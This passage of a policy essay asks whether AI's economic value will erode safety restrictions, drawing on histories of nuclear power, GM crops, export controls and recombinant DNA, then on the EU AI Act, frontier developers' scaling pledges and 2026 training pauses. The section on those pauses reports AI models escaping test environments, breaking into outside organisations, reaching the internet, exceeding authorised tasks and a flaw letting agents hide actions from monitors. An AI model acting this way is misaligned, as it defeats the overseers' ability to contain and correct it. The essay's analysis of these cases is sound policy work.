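With that caution, the comparison gives some idea of which AI restrictions would meet resistance. Patients who expected a model to find treatments for their own diseases would resemble the people who wanted the drugs. A model that let a bank process loans more cheaply would be more like the maize, since most of the bank's customers would see little change.

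### Other valuable technologies that people slowed

Nuclear power and GM crops could be flukes, but there may be more cases like them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value and that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed. Besides nuclear power and GM food, the list includes fracking, human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering, recreational drugs and large areas of medical research.

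Her most striking example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though a vaccine that prevented just a tenth of the deaths would have saved 50,000 lives a year. But most of the people at risk live in poor countries and could not put pressure on an American agency. Nobody knew whether a vaccine would work, either, and none had reached the market two decades after the ban ended.

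Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people assume, even when no one resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, even when economic forces push the other way.

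Grace's list refutes the claim that every valuable technology will overcome resistance. It can't show how often resistance succeeds, because she chose cases where people had slowed something down and did not count the valuable technologies that spread despite objections. Some of the technologies on her list were slowed rather than stopped. Fracking, for example, met fierce opposition in parts of Europe but still transformed American gas production.

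Heninger expects that a long halt to AI could be as uneventful as the halt in American nuclear construction. New nuclear projects in the United States almost stopped for 45 years after 1978, although plants already under construction opened in the 1980s and 1990s. Someone who learned of this in 1978 might have predicted war, economic collapse or a police state, but none of those disasters happened. Heninger thinks regulation probably slowed growth, but other industries kept the economy growing. He also doesn't think work must move abroad when one country restricts it, because most innovation depends on a few places with the right skills, money and laws. Countries that built reactors after American progress stalled still relied on designs from before 1970.

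Such a loss can go unnoticed because people still see their incomes rise. Suppose a restriction lowers a country's growth from 2% to 1.95% a year. After 45 years, income has risen by 138% instead of 144%, leaving the country about 2% poorer than it could have been. But if a rival without the restriction grew at 10% a year from the same starting income, it would be more than twice as rich after ten years, and the gap would be obvious to everyone in the restricted country.

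Heninger's evidence comes from restrictions whose effects resembled the first case, while the erosion argument relies on AI producing the second. His evidence therefore shows that moderate value is not enough to erode restrictions, but it does not refute the argument. Heninger adds that officials don't know that AI will bring explosive growth, only that someone tells them it will, and that such promises sound much like the hype around other inventions.

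One reply is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every industry, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and reports this as a common objection. If AI would have sped up the other industries too, they cannot make up for its absence.

This objection is weaker for nuclear power. Electricity has as many uses as AI, but reactors are only one way to produce it, so restricting them left other sources available. A cap on training would resemble the American nuclear rules if existing models could do most of what the forbidden ones would do.

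### How far the restrictions had loosened by late 2026

Both restrictions have begun to loosen. Mondaq's *Rethinking Nuclear* reports that 38 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and describes changes in several countries that had rejected nuclear power. The table lists those changes alongside the American and EU ones.

| Restriction | Began | Position in late 2026 | Years until the change, or so far |
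|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter American licensing after Three Mile Island | 1979 | Laws and orders since 2024 require faster decisions | 45 |
| Denmark's nuclear ban | 1985 | Still in force while the government studies ending it | 41 |
| Italy's moratorium after the Chernobyl accident | 1987 | The government is dismantling it | 39 |
| EU limits on growing GM crops | Late 1990s | Looser from 2028 for some gene-edited plants only | About 30 |
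| Ireland's nuclear ban | 1999 | Still in force, but the senior governing party supports repeal | 27 |
| Belgium's phase-out law | 2003 | Parliament repealed it in 2025 | 22 |
| Germany's phase-out after Fukushima | 2011 | No reactors running, though the government has expressed regret | 15 |

Ireland's government has reopened the question of nuclear power, which had been closed for decades, partly because of demand from data centres. They use nearly a quarter of the country's electricity, and nuclear-news' *Data centres drive Ireland to reopen nuclear power debate* (2026) reports that their use grew by 10% in a year while other users' grew by 2%.

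The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart the three closed plants. Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy power from two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Together the plants will supply 2.25 gigawatts, about 2% of current US nuclear capacity. They closed because their electricity was too expensive and are reopening because buyers will now pay more for it. The restarts are therefore better evidence about price than about whether safety rules have weakened.

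The rules are changing too. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up the approval of new reactors, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations. Contested licensing hearings often took years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that most must now finish within about a year, and the most complex within 18 months. The commission says that its safety standards have not changed. But it is losing staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that one of its commissioners told Congress the people leaving were the most experienced. If the remaining reviewers have to work faster and miss more faults, the standards will weaken in practice even if their text stays the same. But if the old hearings mostly repeated work that the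 staff had already done, shortening them will save time with little loss of protection.

Data centres can run on power sources other than nuclear. British developers have asked for connections totalling 72 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts. Mortimer and Goldberg (2026), in *AI data centres could undermine UK's emissions goals*, found that four large planned sites were considering gas. Mondaq ranks energy security as the most urgent reason for the return to nuclear power, after the loss of Russian gas in 2022 and the Hormuz crisis of 2026. Expensive gas had already started that return before AI added to it.

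The EU has loosened its rules more narrowly. A regulation adopted in June 2026 covers new genomic techniques, which usually edit a plant's own genes rather than insert genes from another species. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that plants whose changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from the GM rules, mostly from July 2028. To qualify, a plant may have no more than 20 genetic modifications, according to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026). Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify.

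Those two traits made the first GM crops profitable. The crops that Europe resisted in the 1990s therefore remain under the old rules, and governments can still ban their cultivation. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, add that the reform does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. Even this reform took eight years to negotiate. Farming and food organisations supported it, while environmental groups and some small farmers' organisations opposed it. Supporters succeeded by separating gene editing from the older method that the public distrusted, and they left the original restriction largely unchanged.

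Rising payoffs helped loosen the nuclear restrictions, but mostly after two to four decades. Better training methods could make a compute threshold ineffective in far less time.

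## Earlier restrictions that gave way to economic value

Brazil also restricted GM crops, but its ban on GM soybeans gave way after four years, while the EU's limits on cultivation have lasted about thirty. Other governments have dropped restrictions on valuable technologies because too many people broke the rules or because exporters lobbied against them. Some have done so because research showed less danger than people had feared, which is learning rather than erosion.

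### Farmers who planted before the law allowed it

In 1998, Brazilian regulators let the seed company Monsanto field-test a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. The following year, IATP, an American farm-policy institute, reported that Greenpeace, Brazil's environment agency and a consumer group had won a court ruling that barred anyone from using the seeds until a study of their environmental effects was complete.

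Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, on the Argentine border, were already growing genetically modified soybeans from smuggled seed. Inter Press Service, a news agency, dates the planting to 1997. *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) cites American officials who detected the smuggling only in 2001. According to the *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* (Silva, 2005), the new soybeans cut production costs by 20%. Farmers who broke the ban got that saving the same season, without first having to persuade legislators to lift it.

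By March 2003, about 6 million of Brazil's 49 million tonnes of soybeans were GM, according to Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003). In Rio Grande do Sul, the seed producers' association estimated that 70% of soybeans were grown from smuggled seed. The government first allowed farmers to sell that year's harvest, then in September allowed them to plant seed they had saved. Because the September decree contradicted Brazilian law, the vice-president, then acting president, hesitated for three days before signing it, Inter Press Service reported. Congress made the permission permanent in 2005. A year later, GM seed covered 46% of Brazil's soybean land, and by the 2011–12 season, 85%.

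Some people resisted the change. Borges (2004) records that the state of Paraná banned GM soybeans in October 2003 and closed its ports to them. Companies that had obeyed the law and produced certified conventional seed said they would lose their whole local market because of the September decree.

India's restrictions on GM cotton followed a similar course. Under rules from 1989, a company needed a national committee's approval to sell a GM crop. The seed company Mahyco wanted to sell Bt cotton, which contains a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to caterpillars called bollworms. *Bt Cotton in India* (Manjunath 2004), a favourable account, counts about 500 field trials between 1996 and 2001.

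Meanwhile, a small company in Gujarat, Navbharat Seeds, was selling unapproved cotton with the same gene. Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market* (2002) dates the first sales to 1998, while Frontline's *Waking up to GM cotton* gives 2000. Bollworms destroyed whole fields in Gujarat in 2001 but left Navbharat's cotton untouched. Mahyco grew suspicious, tested the plants and found the gene. Bunsha found in *A can of boll worms* that many of the farmers had not known they were breaking a rule. In October, the committee told Gujarat's authorities to uproot the crop, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2001).

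Indian farmers threatened national civil disobedience if the government did not legalise Bt cotton. The government legalised it in March 2002, the day after the farmers held a rally. *Whose Numbers Count?* (2007), by the political scientist Ronald Herring, calls the approval largely a fait accompli, because two state governments had already given in. *Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005) uses Gujarat to illustrate how public policy "chickens out" when mass violation proves profitable.

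Illegal planting continued after legalisation because approved seed was expensive. In 2005, Herring found approved packets selling for 1,450 to 1,800 rupees, unapproved local versions for 300 to 500 and second-generation seed for 10. One estimate that year put the area planted illegally at twice the area planted legally.

People still disagreed about how much the cotton was worth. A survey commissioned by Mahyco and Monsanto's joint venture found that it raised farmers' profits by nearly 80%. A campaign group's study of 100 farmers found yields 15% lower than those of ordinary cotton. Herring asks why farmers would save and breed seeds that ruined them. He met some who travelled by bus to another state to buy varieties that their own state had banned. This is good evidence that farmers expected to profit, but not of whether the cotton was environmentally safe, which the committee was supposed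 to judge.

*Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007) concludes that farmers in both countries spread the seeds beyond the control of governments and of the companies that owned the genes. Monsanto, the developer, wanted GM crops legalised and wanted to be paid for them, but even it could not control how the restriction broke down.

### Machine makers and software exporters

Britain restricted exports of textile machinery to keep foreign rivals from getting the machines that made British cloth cheap, not to protect the public from danger, so its laws resemble today's controls on AI chip exports more than a safety rule. Parliament banned the export of certain stocking-making machines in 1696, acted in 1718 to keep skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and added more bans as industry grew. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes how the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce,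 despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

Parliament repealed the restriction on workers first, in 1824, after a parliamentary committee reported that May that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop determined workers from leaving, according to Hansard, the record of debates. The ban on exporting machinery lasted longer because cloth manufacturers feared foreign competition. Hansard records a speaker in 1825 who saw no sense in treating machines differently from workers but would not propose repeal while the manufacturers were so alarmed. Officials instead began to license exports case by case.

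William Gladstone, the minister who proposed repealing the restrictions on machinery exports in August 1843, told the Commons that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized some of the pieces, the owner could buy them back cheaply and try again, because hardly anyone else wanted an incomplete machine. Another member said legal exports had reached £500,000 in the past year and assumed smugglers had exported twice as much.

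The ban had also become less useful to the cloth manufacturers it protected. Foreign mills had once paid 50% more than British ones for smuggled machines. By 1843 they could buy good machines from Belgium, and Gladstone calculated that repeal would save them only 5–10%. Machinery accounted for at most 5% of the price of cloth, so the ban raised a foreign rival's costs by no more than

5% × 10% = 0.5%.

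At the old smugglers' price, the same calculation gives 2.5%.

The machine makers told Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 of orders. The episode fits Becker's theory of pressure groups well, because the machine makers' stake had grown while the manufacturers' had shrunk. Richard Cobden, a leading free trader, recalled that a few years earlier the manufacturers would have risen "as one man" against such a bill. Some linen producers still objected, but the bill passed its main vote by 96 to 18.

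Charles Hindley, who led the opposition, said smuggling could be stopped, since the government could require every machine maker to submit a list of the machines it built. Gladstone thought that inspecting every outgoing parcel would cost more than the country would accept. Perhaps both men were right, and Britain could have enforced the ban, but only at an expense nobody thought worthwhile.

Smuggling had weakened the ban while its purpose still made sense. By 1843 much of that purpose had also gone, and according to Hansard, Gladstone thought the ban had helped to create the Belgian industry.

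The United States restricted the export of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, partly so that its intelligence agencies could go on reading foreign messages. Few companies minded at first. Until the 1970s, advanced encryption was mostly a secret military and diplomatic tool, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

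In the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times as hard to guess. Faster computers soon made even 56-bit keys too weak. In 1998, a digital-rights group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days. As technology improves, a fixed limit on key length becomes more costly because customers need longer keys every year, whereas a compute threshold restricts less.

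American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites an industry-sponsored study that counted 805 competing encryption products from 35 countries. Supporters of a U.S. Senate bill wanted to allow exports whenever foreign products offered equally strong encryption.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government relaxed its export rules in stages. From 1996 it eased the rules for banks and for products that let the authorities recover the key. In 1998 it lifted its restrictions on most 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. In January 2000 it allowed exports with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it classed as terrorist.

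Industry and privacy groups had lobbied Congress throughout, and by 1999 five committees had worked on a bill to lift the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. CCIA, a trade association that had campaigned for the bill, said the bill prompted the new policy. Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) reports that industry saw the new rules as a victory after a long struggle.

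Economic value may not fully explain why the encryption controls gave way. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* examines why the government abandoned a related plan to have copies of encryption keys held for its use. It lists four explanations: growing public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier research had made little attempt to weigh them. Intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign messages in 2000, so the original reason for the controls remained, but the controls achieved less once foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere.

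### When relaxing a rule is learning

The halt to recombinant DNA research, which Matthew Barnett counts among the moratoria that ended quickly, is the best example of learning. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

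In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special approval.

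Biologists testing the danger had meanwhile found that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979, a team reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did.

Companies also had money at stake in the rules on recombinant DNA research. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. A rival team from Harvard took its insulin experiment to a military laboratory in England that met the strict American containment requirements. Scientists also lobbied hard against bills in Congress that would have put the rules into law. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the interests of scientists and companies strongly influenced how the rules were relaxed.

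When evidence and economic interests both support relaxing a restriction, one clue to which drove the decision is whether regulators first relaxed it for the safest uses or the most valuable ones. The NIH relaxed its rules most for experiments with well-studied, weakened bacteria and kept special review for the genes of powerful toxins. Brazil legalised the plants its farmers already had, without waiting for the study the court had ordered. The United States freed encryption early for banks, which stood to gain a lot but were probably also among the safer customers.

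By this test, India is a mixed case. Illegal planting eroded its restriction, but the approval came after years of trials and might have come anyway. Brazil's government legalised genetically modified soybeans under pressure from an illegal harvest, but the decision might still have been justified, because Americans had grown the same soybeans since 1996.

A numerical example shows why it can be hard to tell learning from erosion. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 1,000, so a restriction that prevents it is worth 100, and the restriction costs 40. If experiments cut the chance to 2%, the restriction is worth only 20, and lifting it is learning. If the cost instead rises to 80 while the danger stays the same, lifting it is erosion and a mistake. If the cost rises to 150, lifting it is still erosion because the danger hasn't changed, but a legislature might reasonably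 do it.

### What separates the restrictions that lasted

The table compares these cases with American nuclear power and GM crops in the EU. The scores are rough judgements, and the size of the payoff is how much people gained over the next best option.

| Restriction | Size of payoff | Who receives it | Substitutes | Ease of evasion | Years to relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery and skilled workers | Medium | Machine makers, workers | Belgian machines, for foreign buyers | High | 129 for machinery licences, 106 for workers |
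| GM soy in Brazil | Large for growers | Many farmers | Ordinary soy at higher cost | High | 4 |
| Bt cotton in India | Large in bad bollworm years, otherwise disputed | Many farmers, seed companies | Pesticides that were losing their effect | High | 13 |
| US encryption exports | Large and growing | Software firms, their customers | Foreign products | High | Nearly 50, but under 10 once mass-market software needed it |
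| Recombinant DNA | Large, but mostly in the future | Researchers, drug firms, patients | Few | Medium | 1 for the moratorium, about 2 for the first NIH rules |
| US nuclear power | Small | Utilities, their customers | Coal, gas | Low | 45 |
| GM crops in the EU | Small | Seed companies, a few farmers | Ordinary crops, imported feed | High in principle, rare in practice | About 30, for some gene-edited plants only |

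A restriction's total lifespan can be a misleading measure of how long it withstood economic pressure. Britain's ban on machinery exports was already about eighty years old when the industrial revolution made the machines very valuable, and India's rules had been in force for seven years when Mahyco's trials began.

Ease of evasion best distinguishes the restrictions that gave way from those that held. People could carry seeds over a border, ship a machine in pieces or copy software, but nobody could secretly build a power station and sell its electricity. The size of the payoff is a weaker guide, since machine makers in 1843 hoped for a modest trade. The availability of substitutes is also a weak guide. A utility that could not build a reactor built a gas plant and kept its customers, but a software firm lost its customers to the foreign substitute, which gave it a reason to fight the controls.

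Europe's restrictions on GM crops are the exception. Seeds are as easy to hide in Spain as in Brazil, but few European farmers evaded the restrictions. One could explain this by saying that a restriction fails when it is easy to evade and the person who evades it profits immediately. However, adding a second condition can make almost any pattern fit its exceptions.

This small number of cases proves very little. Excluding recombinant DNA, which is better explained by learning, four restrictions eroded and two lasted. If four yes-or-no factors were assigned to these six cases by coin toss, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one factor would separate the restrictions that eroded from those that lasted with at most one error. Ease of evasion does no better than that, so the main reason to take it seriously is that the histories show how it worked.

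If the pattern is real, some restrictions on AI will last longer than others. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is nearly as hard to hide as a reactor. Once the model is trained, people can copy it as easily as encryption software. If training comes to need so little hardware that developers can hide it, a cap on training will be more like Brazil's seed ban than the American reactor rules.

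### The restrictions that nobody remembers

Another weakness of these cases is that people know about them because the restrictions failed. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected examples of technologies that states or firms delayed or abandoned even though many people at the time considered them promising or inevitable. By his count, governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The Soviet Union also gave up a national computer network that might have become an early internet.

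Maas argues that people easily miss restrictions that held. A failed restriction leaves a technology everyone can see, while a successful one leaves little except a proposal in an archive, and historians may conclude that the technology would never have worked. Suppose 40 of 100 restrictions eroded and 60 held, and a historian hears of 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. The historian's list would contain 32 failures and 12 successes, so 73% of restrictions would seem to have eroded instead of 40%.

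But an abandoned technology is not always evidence that restraint works. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because they looked too expensive, unworkable or redundant, and others because of political infighting. A government that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because of its cost is not showing restraint. Maas also notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, brought no profit during development and belonged to a single institution. These conditions seem weaker or absent for AI.

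Historians can miss erosion too. Someone who read only Britain's statutes in 1823 would have thought that a restriction on emigrating workers had held for more than a century.

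## What happened to AI rules and company pledges once they became costly

The oldest precautionary restrictions on frontier AI date from 2023, so none has lasted long enough to show lock-in. Erosion can happen much faster. If AI's value causes it, there should already be signs, since Anthropic's revenue alone grew about fourteenfold in a year. This short record has one advantage over the histories of seeds and machinery, which is that people still remember the rules that held as well as those that failed.

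Officials and companies rarely say they weakened a rule only because of its cost, so we have to ask what they would have done differently if their stated reason were the real one.

### The EU's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess loan applications or help the police. A company that sells one must assess its risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that it complies before putting it on the market. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also gave makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts, an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

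In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the EU's AI Act. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The European Commission replied that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one in a package meant to cut costs for business. More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the package.

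The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, and companies would use the standards to test whether theirs are. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish them in 2025 but did not. Without them, a small firm selling software to hospitals, or any lawyers it paid for advice, would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

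Lobbying and missing standards could each explain a delay, but they would probably lead the EU to postpone different duties. The companies had also asked for a pause in the duties on developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The EU kept those duties, which did not depend on the missing standards because developers could follow a code of practice finished in July 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, the limit would be about $390 million. If lobbying alone had determined the EU's choices, it would probably have relaxed these duties too.

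The lack of standards, the official reason for the delay, does not fully explain it. The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties soon after the standards were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. The final law fixed the dates instead, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive a year early. Fixed dates help businesses plan, but that reason concerns cost rather than missing standards.

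The same law also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The EU was therefore adding some restrictions while loosening others, though few legitimate businesses lose anything from this ban.

The delay is therefore partly erosion, because the danger of a biased hiring system had not shrunk and businesses helped win a longer postponement than the missing standards required. But the lack of standards would have justified some delay even without lobbying. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, economic pressure will be the more likely explanation.

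### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Companies can change their own pledges without a vote in parliament, so pledges should erode sooner than laws. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tied each to stricter safeguards.

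Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same protection. If a model still in training was as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place. In the worst case, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely.

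Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this exception grew. The policy's 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

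Anthropic also narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025, shortly before first applying it that month. On 14 May it decided that the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to a model's weights. The company argued that the models did not warrant such protection. It may have been right, but a company struggling to meet the standard would also have had a reason to narrow it. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

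### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers moved from the first group to the second. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

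It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.
- All its close rivals can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

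Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. The company has revised the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had come to care more about growth and competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models. None of these reasons is evidence that the models had become safer, so the change did not come from learning that the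 risks were lower.

Anthropic also says that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it weakened the pledge before the pledge had required a pause. If the erosion argument is right, restrictions should weaken soon after they begin to constrain companies, but Anthropic weakened its pledge when it only expected to be constrained.

Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive duties. On their view, Anthropic would not have kept its old promise but might keep the new one. They came to prefer the new policy for its honesty, though they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own pledges.

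On this reading, the pledge eroded at a different time but for much the same reason, because a pause would have been so expensive that the pledge was hard to believe. But a pause would have been expensive because of competition. A developer with no rivals could have paused for a year and sold the same model afterwards, however valuable AI was. Anthropic's pledge is therefore good evidence that AI's economic value erodes a restriction one company adopts alone, but weaker evidence that it erodes a law binding every company.

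### Other developers' exceptions

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar safety policies, and some of those policies also allow for changes in response to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

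Google DeepMind's 2025 framework states that some protections do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on what other developers do. Meta treated a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might no longer qualify if a rival's already enabled the same one.

Each exception is reasonable for one company, but together they make all the pledges, however sincere, depend on the least careful developer. As an invented example, suppose each of twelve developers has a 5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, in the first year and 71% over two years. Once one did, the others could relax their safeguards without breaking their policies, though they might choose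 not to.

A company can also formally keep its pledge while deciding for itself what the pledge requires. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a model at the "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Such a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026. By late October it was suggesting a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for processing invoices and selling it to ordinary subscribers at half its predecessor's price.

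If OpenAI's protections work, the rule served its purpose and allowed a useful product. Otherwise, the rule eroded even though nobody changed its wording. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that it had met it.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work in 2026, but none of the pauses in the table began because a model had reached a capability threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the first of OpenAI's two training pauses. The second began in September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) explain how it ended.

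| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and the company's largest planned run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
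| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, restricted internet access and resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authorised tasks as well as OpenAI wanted | Release of this model | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November |

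During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The pause ended after OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring, so it is not an example of a restriction eroding.

But OpenAI alone judged that the repairs were sufficient, and it didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its safeguards in production, but The Straits Times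 reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI faced strong commercial pressure throughout. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even so, OpenAI had scrapped its previous flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and gone nearly two months without a replacement, which a company that always put revenue first would not have done.

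Waiting may also have been good business. A bank does not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already informed more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Another break-in could have driven customers away and led to lawsuits. The pauses show that developers will accept a short delay to fix a problem that also threatens their own business. They provide little evidence about whether developers would pause for several months over a danger that mostly threatens other people. Eleven days is too short for much unused hardware to build up or for many customers to leave.

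### State laws that passed anyway

The best evidence against the erosion argument is that American states added AI rules as the industry grew richer. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to a count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, the trade association that had campaigned against encryption controls, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

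California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year before signing this one. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down.

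New York weakened its rules in a similar way. Its legislature passed a bill that banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 removed the ban and came close to California's law. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Before their laws took effect, both states dropped the provision that would have stopped a developer from selling a model but kept the requirement to publish information.

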